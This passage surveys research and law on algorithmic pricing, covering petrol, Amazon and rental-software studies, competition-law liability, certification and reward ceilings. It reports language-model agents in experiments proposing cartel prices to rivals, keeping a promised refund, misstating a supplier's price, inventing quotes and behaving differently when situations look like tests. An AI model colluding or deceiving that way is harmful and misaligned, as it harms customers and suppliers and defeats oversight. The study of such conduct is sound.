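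No public record lists the stations that use such software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. For each station, they looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of three measures: how often it changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. On average, stations with such a break went from 6 price changes a day to 9, and their reaction time fell from 64 minutes to 54. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the three measures changed within four weeks of each other. The researchers identified 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017. A trade magazine reported that the software had become available in Germany that summer.

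A simple comparison found almost no effect on margins, but stations may adopt software because competition has become tougher, which would hide any increase. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. Head offices sometimes subsidise new technology, and conditions at one station are unlikely to affect that decision. Using this method, the researchers estimated that adoption raised the average margin by 0.8 cents, or 9 per cent. The estimate would be wrong if brands changed their pricing policies in other ways at the same time, although predicting adoption from local broadband quality gave similar results.

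The effect depended on local competition. Average margins did not change significantly at stations with no rival in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted algorithmic pricing, but rose by 3.2 cents, or 38 per cent, if both did. Pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds 2 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

Only about 100 postcodes had two adopters, and the size of the effect has varied between versions of the study. Assad reported an effect of 28 per cent in an earlier draft, and Clark and Ershov give almost 40 per cent for a later version that covers markets with two or three stations. That later version also used four measures of behaviour and classified only about 20 per cent of stations as adopters, down from 30 per cent. The pattern has been more stable, and in the published version Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024)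 still find that margins rise in these small markets only if every station adopts.

This pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software had only predicted demand or wholesale costs better, stations without rivals should have gained too. A station might seem to have adopted software when it was only reacting to a rival that had, but the researchers answer that this cannot be common, because 390 two-station postcodes had just one apparent adopter. The identity of the software is less certain. The trade magazine named the Danish company a2i as a supplier, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany.

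### Did the petrol software learn to collude?

Where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its increases. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted the algorithms. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting would not be profitable, because the rival would always match the cut.

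Stations might match a nearby rival's price cut to enforce collusion, but they would also lower their prices if they were maximising only that day's profit. The researchers had no sales data, so they could not calculate whether undercutting would have been profitable. The evidence for collusion is therefore weaker than the evidence that competition declined.

The delay fits learning, but much faster learning than in the Q-learning simulations. At nine price changes a day, a station makes about 3,300 pricing decisions in a year, whereas the Q-learners needed about 850,000 periods to settle. Clark and Ershov report that developers train petrol software on past data before stations use it, which could explain some of the difference. However, a2i does not mention experimenting with prices in its description of its program, and other suppliers have published even less. The delay could also have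 an ordinary cause, such as owners taking time to trust the software's recommendations.

It is also unclear how long the higher margins lasted. If both stations in a market adopted pricing algorithms in mid-2017 and their margins rose a year later, the data cover only about six months of the increase.

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, used records of which software each Swedish fuel station ran between 2021 and 2023, and so did not have to infer adoption. Only a handful of stations used AI. Their margins were somewhat lower on average than without AI, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This doesn't contradict the German result, because with so few stations using AI, they can rarely have had a rival that also used it. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) still described AI pricing of fuel in the country as experimental.

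Most of the pricing software in Sweden followed fixed rules. In markets with two stations, rule-based programs also seemed to respond to price cuts faster than people did, so a quick response does not by itself show that a program has learned anything.

### How faster software raises prices without an agreement

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied the pricing of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Some retailers had software that could change prices more often than their rivals' software and respond automatically to rivals' prices.

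Faster responses can discourage a slower rival from cutting its price. Suppose that, in the two-seller market used for the Q-learners, one seller changes its price once a week, and the other's software reacts within an hour by choosing whichever price earns the most at that moment. If the slow seller cuts its price, the fast one will lower its own long before the week is over, so the slow seller will win few extra customers.

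This is the same price leadership that can arise between a patient and an impatient agent, but here the sellers differ in speed. The slow seller again charges about 1.63 and the fast one about 1.54. The slow seller earns about 6 per cent more than it would at the competitive price, and the fast one about 30 per cent more.

Neither seller needs to threaten the other, so the forced-cut audit would detect only ordinary price-following. This behaviour could explain high prices without collusion, and banning agreements would not prevent it.

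Shoppers may not notice when prices are above the competitive level. In an example from *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), three websites sell the same pack of Allegra, an allergy medicine, for $17, $14 and $13. Someone who pays $13 may think they have found the competitive price, but all three prices could be above it.

The price records show that retailers used software of different speeds. The evidence that this raised prices is less direct, because Brown and MacKay estimated the effect by simulating a market in which the retailers had equal technology. A more traditional explanation for the price differences between retailers is that many customers don't compare prices, and Brown and MacKay present their explanation as an addition to it.

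### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Many merchants on Amazon use repricing tools, which automatically change their prices in response to rivals. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by Musolff, found that merchants lowered their prices by 17 per cent on average when they started using such a tool. Market prices fell by nearly 10 per cent, so automation benefited customers at first.

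Companies that sell pricing algorithms developed "resetting" strategies to avoid price wars. Suppose two merchants each charge one cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than 15 dollars. Starting from 20 dollars, they will undercut each other until they reach 15 and stay there. If one of them returns to 20 dollars every night, the other's rule will raise its price to 19.99, and the undercutting will start again. If prices fall steadily over the day, the average will be about 17.50 dollars instead of 15.

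A resetting strategy works less well with many sellers. If a third merchant stays at 15 dollars, a program that follows the cheapest rival will stay there too. Musolff found that after a merchant adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both market prices and competitors' prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent.

That increase could roughly cancel the initial benefit to customers. If the price of a 20-dollar product fell by 9.67 per cent and then rose by 11.4 per cent, it would end up at 20.13 dollars. But the two figures come from different groups of products, so this example only illustrates their size.

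The cycles resemble those in Klein's simulations, in which Q-learners undercut each other until one returned to a high price. But on Amazon, people designed the resets, so the cycles are not evidence that software learned to coordinate. Musolff found that the data best fit a model in which each merchant chooses a pricing rule and then lets the software follow it. The model predicts that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price, and that prices could rise significantly as more merchants adopt resetting. At the time of the study, cycles were still rare, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

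Other evidence from Amazon suggests that learning algorithms can benefit consumers who compare only a few products (Zhao, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*). Zhao did not observe which sellers used algorithms but inferred it from how closely their prices moved together. Prices can also move together because sellers have the same costs, so this evidence is weaker than a record of which software each seller used.

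### Rents set by shared software

Many large American landlords use software that recommends a rent for each apartment. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied annual rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used archived websites, press releases and social media to find out which management companies adopted the software and when. By 2019, about a quarter of the 37,216 buildings in their data used it.

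Most users had either the YieldStar or the LRO program. YieldStar belonged to RealPage, which bought LRO in December 2017 and later faced lawsuits over its software. Property managers decide whether to accept each recommended rent, so the programs are not strictly autonomous agents, but managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of the recommendations.

The software could raise rents by responding faster to demand or by setting rents as if its users were a single landlord. Calder-Wang and Kim compared each explanation's predictions with what happened.

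| Comparison | Faster response to demand | Rents set jointly | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in the 2008–2010 recession | Users charge less and have fewer vacancies | Users charge more and have more vacancies | Users charged less and had fewer vacancies |
| Users and non-users in the recovery | Users charge more and have more vacancies | Users charge more and have more vacancies | Users charged more and had more vacancies |
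| Neighbourhoods with more users of the same program | Users' rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Users' rents are higher and occupancy is lower | Users' rents were higher and occupancy was lower |

The recession results are good evidence that the software responded faster to demand, which can make a market more efficient. The neighbourhood results suggest that the software also coordinated rents. Strong local demand would not explain the neighbourhood results, because it should raise occupancy as well as rents, but higher costs in neighbourhoods with many users could explain them.

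The researchers estimated how tenants in ten cities respond to rents. If a typical building raises its rent by 1 per cent, it loses about 3.3 per cent of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data do so together, they lose only about 1.3 per cent, because tenants have fewer alternatives. The researchers then calculated how far above cost landlords would set rents if each maximised its own profit, or if users of the same program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each mark-up from the actual rent gives the cost implied by each assumption. Under the correct assumption, these costs should be unrelated to factors that affect mark-ups but not costs.

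Before the acquisition, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar users and among LRO users. It found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in 2019 joint pricing added an average of 25 dollars a month to the rent of each apartment using the software. They put the total at about 1.5 billion dollars a year, but 25 dollars a month for the 4.2 million apartments they cite would be 1.26 billion.

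### Joint pricing without collusion?

Calder-Wang and Kim's test shows that rents are more consistent with landlords maximising joint profit than individual profit. It does not show that landlords would punish a building that charged less, so it does not establish collusion in the sense used here. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software's code and do not claim to have observed coordination itself.

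The software could also have set rents jointly by mistake, like the sellers that misjudged demand because their prices always moved together. RealPage says it uses combined, anonymous rent data to help estimate how tenants respond to price. If many buildings in the data raised their rents at the same time, the software might estimate that a building raising its rent alone would lose only 1.3 per cent of its tenants instead of 3.3 per cent. The researchers do not know which figure the software uses. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* uses the researchers' demand estimates to test its results about such errors in a more realistic market.

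Sharing information can also change rents without collusion, because better data about demand may lead each landlord to choose different prices. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to separate this effect from collusion.

The 25-dollar increase may seem small for landlords acting together. According to a PYMNTS article, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol explain this by pointing out that apartment buildings are usually almost full. When one building raises its rent, the others have little room for the tenants who leave, so landlords gain less from coordinating. This would explain the small effect, but it does not show whether the landlords coordinated.

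The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimates the cost of coordination, but it is not independent confirmation. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024), the estimate relies on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study for figures on how tenants respond to rent increases. In that version, a building that raised its rent by 1 per cent lost 4.8 per cent of its tenants, compared with 3.3 per cent in the current estimate.

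### Language models in live markets

None of these studies contains a confirmed case of language models colluding by themselves in a live market. The German petrol data end in 2018, the rent data in 2019 and the Swedish petrol data in 2023, before firms could have used current models to set prices. In October 2026, Lee called the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice substantial, but the field studies Lee cited covered older software at petrol stations and online retailers.

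This is weak evidence that such collusion is not happening. A merchant can ask a language model for a price without telling anyone, and the method used for German petrol stations might not detect this. That method identifies stations that start changing their prices more often, but Lee's Claude and Gemini agents almost stopped changing theirs after about 30 periods. Researchers would need records like Friberg's, showing which firms used a language model and when they started.

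## What does the law forbid, and who is liable?

Competition law forbids firms from agreeing not to compete, but it does not forbid high prices. A court examining an agent's prices therefore has to ask how the agent arrived at them and whether anything in that process counts as an agreement.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

The US Sherman Act requires an agreement, so similar prices alone do not break it. According to *Algorithmic Price-Fixing*, an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, plaintiffs need evidence of an agreement or "plus factors", which are signs that the firms coordinated instead of deciding independently. EU and UK law also cover "concerted practices". A concerted practice does not require a promise between the firms, but direct or indirect contact must have influenced how they compete.

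The law requires an agreement for a practical reason. Suppose a seller in Lee's four-firm market keeps its price at 2.05 because it expects rivals to respond to a price cut. To forbid this, a court would have to order the seller to ignore how its rivals will react, or work out the right price itself. An order not to make agreements is much easier to obey. But customers pay the same 2.05 whether or not the sellers agreed on it, and the law protects them only if they did.

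### Software that carries out a human cartel

In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. They set their repricing software to undercut every seller except each other. If a third seller charged £10, both could drop to £9.99 and stop there, instead of undercutting each other down towards cost.

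When the software malfunctioned, employees complained by email. One wrote, "Presume your software is broken, so had to remove you from ignore list", according to a review of algorithmic pricing cases on Mondaq. The case was legally simple because people had made the agreement and the software only carried it out. The CMA's blog post *AI and collusion* (2026) calls such conduct "unambiguously illegal".

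### Rivals that share a pricing provider

Competitors can also coordinate through a company that serves them all. Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking platform, told travel agencies it was capping discounts and then applied a 3 per cent cap through its software. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2016 that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and tacitly accepted it. An agency could defend itself by showing that it had objected publicly or systematically given discounts above the cap.

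The RealPage cases test a similar idea in American law. The Justice Department and several states sued the rent software company in 2024. Oregon Business Report's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026) relays the Oregon attorney general's account of the allegations that landlords gave RealPage private data, such as their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies. RealPage allegedly pooled the data to recommend rents and pushed property managers to accept the recommendations automatically.

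RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. These are the main terms of the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), with some narrow exceptions:

- RealPage may not use other owners' nonpublic data when its software calculates a rent.
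- It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Those models may not pick up geographic patterns finer than a state.
- Any limit on daily changes in the recommended rent must be the same in both directions. A setting that allowed rises of 5 per cent but falls of only 2 per cent would break this rule.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one.
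- A court-appointed monitor checks that the company complies.

These terms would not have changed the results of the language-model pricing experiments. The agents saw only their rivals' past prices, which real shops publish, and the settlement still allows the use of public data. The settlement may also leave any errors in the software's estimates of how tenants respond to rent uncorrected, because a building's own records come from years when its rivals' rents were also changing.

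In October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements in another RealPage case, under which 41 property companies will pay renters $359.9 million. The companies deny breaking the law. The approval dismisses the claims only against them, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the lawsuit as settled. *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish report from Realtid, says that RealPage is not among the companies that settled and that the case against it continues.

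The payment is less than a third of the 1.26 billion dollars that Calder-Wang and Kim's figures imply for 2019 alone. The two amounts cover different tenants and years, and a settlement reflects the chance that the renters would have lost. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, joint pricing would remain profitable even after paying this much several years later.

Perlman (2026), in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*, reports that a North Carolina court refused to dismiss the states' lawsuit despite the federal settlement. The ruling only allows the states to try to prove their claims. The settlements do not decide whether landlords who rely on the same software have made an agreement.

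### Agents that learn to keep prices high alone

The law is weakest when each firm runs its own agent and the agents never communicate. The review on Mondaq concludes that Article 101, the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, does not cover programs that reach high prices through reinforcement learning without human agreement or awareness. Another article on Mondaq says the UK ban does not cover tacit coordination either, because the ban requires a meeting of human minds. Matching price cuts, as GPT-5.2 tends to do, would therefore probably not break either ban, even if it made undercutting unprofitable.

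The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. This determines who is liable for an infringement, but it does not close the gap left by the lack of an agreement.

Existing law may still reach learned coordination in several ways, most clearly when agents exchange messages. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of 2.15 dollars to the other vending agents. If a real shop's agent sent that email and a rival's agent accepted, a court would have an offer and an acceptance in writing. Selling at 2.14 dollars afterwards would be no defence in the United States, where courts condemn price-fixing agreements whether or not they work. Even an unanswered proposal could be risky, because the Federal Trade Commission has used its power over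 unfair competition against invitations to collude. The main uncertainty is whether two programs can make an agreement when no person at either firm knew about it.

The UK can also act without proving that firms reached an agreement or understanding. In a market investigation, the CMA can look for whatever is weakening competition and order changes, including the sale of part of a business. This approach suits learned collusion well, and it would also cover high prices that do not depend on agents punishing rivals for undercutting them. But the CMA does not fine firms for past prices in these investigations, so firms have less reason to check their agents in advance.

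Regulators have so far concentrated on shared data. In March 2026, the CMA announced an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. In July 2025, a senior European Commission official said that several cartel investigations involved algorithmic pricing. Poland is investigating banks that may have coordinated loan prices using a common credit database. The hotel and bank cases are more like RealPage than like agents learning alone.

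A columnist in Mint has the opposite worry, that existing doctrine already covers autonomous agents and may be applied too broadly. Courts could go too far if they treated the choice of a popular pricing model as a sign of agreement. But thousands of sellers might use the same language model because it is cheap, and few of them would know which model their rivals use.

### New statutes on pricing algorithms

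Several American states have passed laws aimed at pricing software. They differ mainly in whether they cover software that uses public data and whether liability still requires an agreement.

| Law | Prices covered | Covers public data about rivals? | What makes the use unlawful? | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | All industries | Yes | A conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price | In force since January 2026 |
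| New York, section 340-b(3) | Rents | Yes, as the court read it | Knowingly or recklessly following the software | Attorney general may not enforce it for now |
| Connecticut, HB 8002 | Rents | No | Using the software to set rents or occupancy | In force since January 2026 |
| New Jersey, FAIR Act | Rents | Mostly no | Paying for a coordinating service, or providing one | Takes effect in July 2027 |

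California's law covers software that "two or more persons" use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Two shops that use the same language model and feed it each other's public prices might meet that definition, but they would break the law only if they had also conspired or someone had coerced one of them into adopting the price. An earlier draft would have banned algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that part, according to Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025).

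AB 325 may matter more for how cases begin, because a plaintiff must now show only that a conspiracy is plausible, without ruling out independent action. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* calls this a dramatically lower standard, but Brumfield (2026) says in *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* that most California courts already applied it. A low threshold is especially useful to plaintiffs in cases about autonomous agents, because the best evidence is in prompts and logs that outsiders cannot see until a case reaches disclosure. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million per violation.

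New York tried to solve the agreement problem with section 340-b(3), which treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software with a "coordinating function". RealPage challenged the provision as a restriction on speech. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge stopped the attorney general from enforcing it while the case continues, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026).

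The judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which a state may restrict only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. New York's restriction did not distinguish between public and nonpublic data, so it would have stopped a landlord from following the advice of a consultant who had used software to analyse public rents. The judge called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). New York has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request. The ruling does not prevent private lawsuits, and it leaves in force a separate ban on helping landlords to agree not to compete.

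A law limited to nonpublic data misses learning agents that can collude using only public prices, while a law that covers public data may restrict too much ordinary advice. The speech argument might be weaker for an autonomous agent, because it sets the price itself instead of recommending one to a person. The New York ruling concerned recommendations, so it does not settle that question.

### Lies to customers, suppliers and other traders

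A firm can deceive without another firm's agreement, and the law that applies depends on who received the false statement. Consumer law holds businesses to the strictest standard. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

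The CMA's March 2026 paper, *Agentic AI and Consumers*, likewise states that consumer law "applies whether decisions are made by people or by AI", according to Paul, Weiss' *Enforcement on algorithmic pricing starts to bite in Europe*. Osborne Clarke reports that fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. If a shop's agent promised a refund and then kept the money, as Opus 4.6 did, the shop would have little defence, even if nobody there had read the exchange.

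Because suppliers are businesses, they usually have to rely on the law of fraud or misrepresentation. To prove fraud, a supplier normally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda when the price was $1.35. The model's context showed the true price, but a human owner might never have seen the email. Under English law, a supplier that signed a contract because of a false statement can claim damages without proving fraud, unless the other side proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A firm whose own invoices show $1.35 would struggle to prove that.

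Liability for manipulating financial markets often depends on intent. US law on futures trading defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. In 2015, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with software, and the programmer who built it testified that Coscia had asked for orders that worked like a decoy. When a program learns to spoof by trial and reward, nobody has made such a request, so that evidence of intent is missing. EU market-abuse rules depend less on intent. A regulator can act against orders that are likely to give misleading signals, although criminal liability generally still requires intent.

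### Whose knowledge counts?

Courts could consider what the people who built or bought the program knew. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known of the mistake, it looked at what the programmer knew. That worked because the program followed fixed rules that a person had written. The same approach may not work for a language model that invents a quote, because nobody wrote a rule that made it do so.

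Another approach is to treat the agent's notes as the firm's knowledge. Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act and later proposed minimum prices anyway. If a sales manager had written the same notes, a prosecutor would use them against the company. But such notes can be unreliable, and this rule would give firms a reason to choose agents that write nothing down.

A more workable test is whether the firm should have foreseen its agent's conduct. The EU's Court of Justice applied a version of this test in a 2016 case in which an outside contractor had used one client's bid to prepare rival bids. It held that a client could be liable if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, expect regulators to ask whether a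 firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its agent's conduct.

This test becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. In 2023, a firm that deployed a pricing agent could plausibly say that nobody knew what it would do. That would be harder to argue for a firm that lets a model email its rivals in late 2026, after Andon Labs has repeatedly reported agents forming cartels. The test also gives firms a reason to check how their agents behave, because the results, if kept, are some evidence that they took care.

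### Banning algorithms with collusive properties

Harrington, whose definition of collusion relies on reward and punishment, proposed in 2018 that the law should forbid certain algorithms instead of looking for an agreement between firms. Researchers would let learning programs compete in simulated markets and look for properties that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive. They would then check that prices fall when programs cannot adopt those properties. Courts could then forbid algorithms that have them. One candidate property is responding to a rival's price cut so strongly that the rival loses money by making it.

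A ban on pricing programs that punish price cuts is attractive because a court can examine a program more directly than a manager's mind. But the ban would miss several causes of high prices. It would not cover Tran and Yu's agents that had trained against tit-for-tat, because they ignored price cuts. Nor would it cover a fast retailer that merely follows a slower one's prices.

The ban could also cover honest sellers. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price responds to every cut in full, and customers often like such promises. With language models, it is unclear what the law would ban, because the behaviour depends on both the model and its prompt. GPT-5.2 stopped punishing price cuts when its instructions changed, and a firm could change the prompt the day after an inspection.

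### Strict liability for deployers

Under strict liability, a firm would pay for the harm its agent's prices caused, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. Firms could not gain by staying ignorant, and courts would not have to decide whether two programs can agree. The rule would also cover spurious collusion.

Harm is hard to measure because it is the gap between the actual price and the competitive price, and nobody can observe the competitive price in a real market. Small errors in estimating it can greatly change the damages. In Keppo and colleagues' five-agent markets, correcting the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.31 raises the overpayment from 0.04 to 0.20 per unit, which would make the damages five times as large.

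Strict liability could also make firms liable for outcomes they do not control. In Lee's experiment, a Gemini seller's prices depended on which models its three rivals used, and firms rarely know which models their rivals use. These objections are much weaker for false statements to customers and suppliers, so strict liability suits deception better than high prices. The true price or the promised refund is usually on record, and the firm's own agent made the statement.

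### Liability for vendors

A vendor can already be liable if it passes information between rivals. The CMA warns pricing consultants that they may break the law if they use confidential information from competing businesses to advise those businesses. California's law covers people who distribute a common pricing algorithm as well as its users. In a proposed class action, drivers accuse Marathon, BP and other fuel retailers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to the software company Kalibrate, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*.

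Liability is harder to justify for companies that sell general language models. RealPage knew that its customers were landlords, whereas the developer of a general model may not know that a merchant is using it to set prices. Fish and colleagues found that a few words in the merchant's prompt could raise prices, and the developer did not write those words. But only the developer can retrain the model, and one change would reach every merchant that uses it. It would be reasonable to hold developers responsible for conduct that appears under ordinary instructions and that they could have found by testing, such as proposing cartels by email. Merchants would be responsible for their prompts and for any channels they open for communicating with rivals.

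### Certification before deployment

Under a certification scheme, an agent could make market decisions only after passing tests for collusion and deception. The tests could reveal problems before customers were harmed, without a court having to work out years later what the competitive price would have been. A certificate could also set conditions, such as a ban on messages to competitors.

A pass in one market may be weak evidence about another, however. Tran and Yu's agents enforced high prices only after they met copies of themselves, so a test against other rivals could have missed this. Opus 5 joined a cartel in every Arena game and Opus 5.5 joined none, so a certificate for one version could not be relied on for the next. Some models also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Mandatory certification would be expensive for small merchants, and if only a few approved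 agents remained, more rivals would use the same one. It makes more sense to start certification with agents that can contact competitors or that set prices across a large share of a market than with every shop's repricing tool.

### If the price leader profits least

All of these proposals have to decide which firm should pay. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini generally led price increases but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers. The two-seller market with one slow and one fast seller makes it possible to calculate what this means for penalties. These are the results per period, compared with ordinary competition:

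| | Slow seller, which leads | Fast seller, which follows |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Extra profit | 0.014 | 0.068 |
| Overpayment by its customers | 0.059 | 0.036 |

The leader's customers pay about 62 per cent of the overpayment, but the leader receives only 17 per cent of the extra profit. If fines removed each firm's gain, the follower would pay most of the total. If each firm instead paid damages equal to its own customers' overpayment, the leader would pay four times what it gained, while the follower would keep almost half of its extra profit.

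Damages would still work in this example, because the leader would stop leading and the follower's price would then fall too. The leader is the easiest firm to deter because it has little to lose by competing. But the rule would impose the heaviest penalty on a firm that earned little and made no agreement. That firm would be punished for raising its own price, which firms are generally free to do.

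The leader in the table earns less than its rivals but more than it would under competition, so leading is in its interest even without an agreement. A court that compared the leader's profit only with its rivals' could also be misled into inferring an agreement. Conduct against a firm's own interest is one of the plus factors from which American courts infer one, and a seller that keeps its price up while rivals take its customers seems to fit. The court should instead compare the leader's profit with what it would have earned by competing.

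## Does limiting the profit objective prevent collusion and deception?

Liability gives firms a reason to restrain their agents, and the most obvious way to do so is to stop asking them to maximise profit. Some changes to the goal lower prices, but those that sound most moderate, such as a ceiling on the reward, make it easier for firms to keep prices high together.

### A reward that grows more slowly than profit

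In Lee's four-firm market, an agent that maximises profit keeps its price at the monopoly level if its discount factor is at least 0.56. The most profitable price cut would raise its profit from 0.2011 to 0.355 for one period, but competition would then reduce its profit to 0.0815 in every later period.

Suppose the agent's reward is instead the logarithm of its profit. Every doubling of profit then adds the same amount to the reward, so extra profit matters less to an agent that already earns a lot. The best cut is still the same one, because more profit still means more reward. It now gains the agent ln(0.355/0.2011) = 0.568, and each later period of competition costs it ln(0.2011/0.0815) = 0.903. The agent holds the high price when

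$$\delta \ge \frac{0.568}{0.568+0.903} \approx 0.39$$

The agent that values additional profit less needs less patience to collude. Undercutting the collusive price multiplies its profit by less than 1.8, while competition divides it by almost 2.5. Because its objective is the logarithm of profit, proportional changes are what matter, so the loss from competition outweighs the gain from undercutting.

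Spagnolo (1999), in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition*, proved a general version of this result for human managers. Research on company accounts had found that managers prefer steady profits to fluctuating ones, which implies a concave objective, in which each extra unit of profit adds less than the one before. Such managers value the extra profit from a price cut less and fear the low profits of a price war more, so they can sustain any collusive agreement with less patience than an owner who simply maximises profit would need.

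The effect is stronger when the same firms meet in several markets, as Spagnolo (1999) showed in *On Interdependent Supergames*. Suppose a firm sells in two markets like Lee's, and its agent's reward is the logarithm of total profit. If the firm has different rivals in each market, a price cut in one market brings a price war only there, and the agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.48 to hold its price. If the same rivals sell in both markets and respond in both, 0.39 is enough. With plain profit as the reward, the threshold is 0.56 in either case.

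An agent that meets these thresholds can sustain a high price but won't necessarily do so. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 could already sustain one, and a logarithmic reward gives it no new reason to compete.

### A reward with a ceiling

Capping the agent's reward at the monopoly profit of 0.2011 removes its reason to cut its price, however impatient it is. The price cut would gain it nothing, while the competition afterwards would still cost it 0.120 a period.

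Lowering the ceiling on rewarded profit only lowers the price at which firms gain nothing by undercutting each other. For example, if the reward stops rising at a profit of 0.15, four firms that all charge 1.63 each earn exactly 0.15, and none can increase its reward by charging less.

| Reward | Gain from the best cut | Loss in each period of competition | Lowest discount factor that sustains the high price |
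|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.154 | 0.120 | 0.56 |
| Logarithm of profit | 0.568 | 0.903 | 0.39 |
| Profit up to 0.2011 | 0 | 0.120 | 0 |
| Profit up to 0.15 | 0 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Profit up to 0.0815 | 0 | 0 | No gain from a high price |

Only a ceiling at or below the competitive profit removes the gain from high prices, but it also removes the reason to compete. If all firms charge the same price, anywhere between 1.33 and about 2.71, each earns at least 0.0815, so an agent with that ceiling is indifferent among those prices. Lee's Claude agents opened at 2.50, and with this ceiling they would have had no reason to lower their prices. The right ceiling also changes with the market. If a fifth seller entered, the competitive profit would fall to about 0.06, and a ceiling still set at 0.0815 would let all five hold a price of about 1.42 instead of 1.31.

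A capped agent may keep its price high without any threat of punishment. If so, a forced price cut would reveal no enforcement, and the outcome would not be collusion as defined here, although customers would pay just as much. Spagnolo's managers, by contrast, choose whatever earns the firm most when their own pay is unaffected, so they would undercut rivals if they did not risk losing later bonuses.

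These managers receive a salary plus a fixed bonus when profit reaches a target. If the target is the firm's share of monopoly profit, a manager who undercuts rivals earns no extra bonus that period and then gets none during the price war. Spagnolo, who later published this work as *Managerial incentives and collusive behavior* (2005), concludes that such contracts can sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor. This might also explain why shareholders tolerate managers whose pay barely depends on performance.

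A profit ceiling is more promising against deception than against collusion. A vending agent with a target of $5,000 that is on course to earn $8,000 honestly gains nothing from inventing a supplier's quote. An agent on course for $3,000 has as much reason to lie as it would without the ceiling, and one unsure of reaching the target may lie to make sure of it. The ceiling works only if the agent can comfortably reach it honestly.

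### Counting only current profit

An agent that ignores the future has no reason to fear retaliation, and the DeepSeek agents that Keppo and colleagues gave a discount factor of zero did price competitively. But learning errors, like those in Cho and Williams' model, can raise prices even when agents ignore the future.

Keppo and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, five times per condition. Two short-sighted agents settled at an average price of 1.05, far below the competitive price of 1.47. This was a mistake rather than fierce competition, because by the demand formula each earned about 0.023 a period, and either could have earned about 0.079 by raising its own price to 1.33. The patient agents made the opposite mistake, settling at 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. They earned only about 7 per cent more than they would have by competing.

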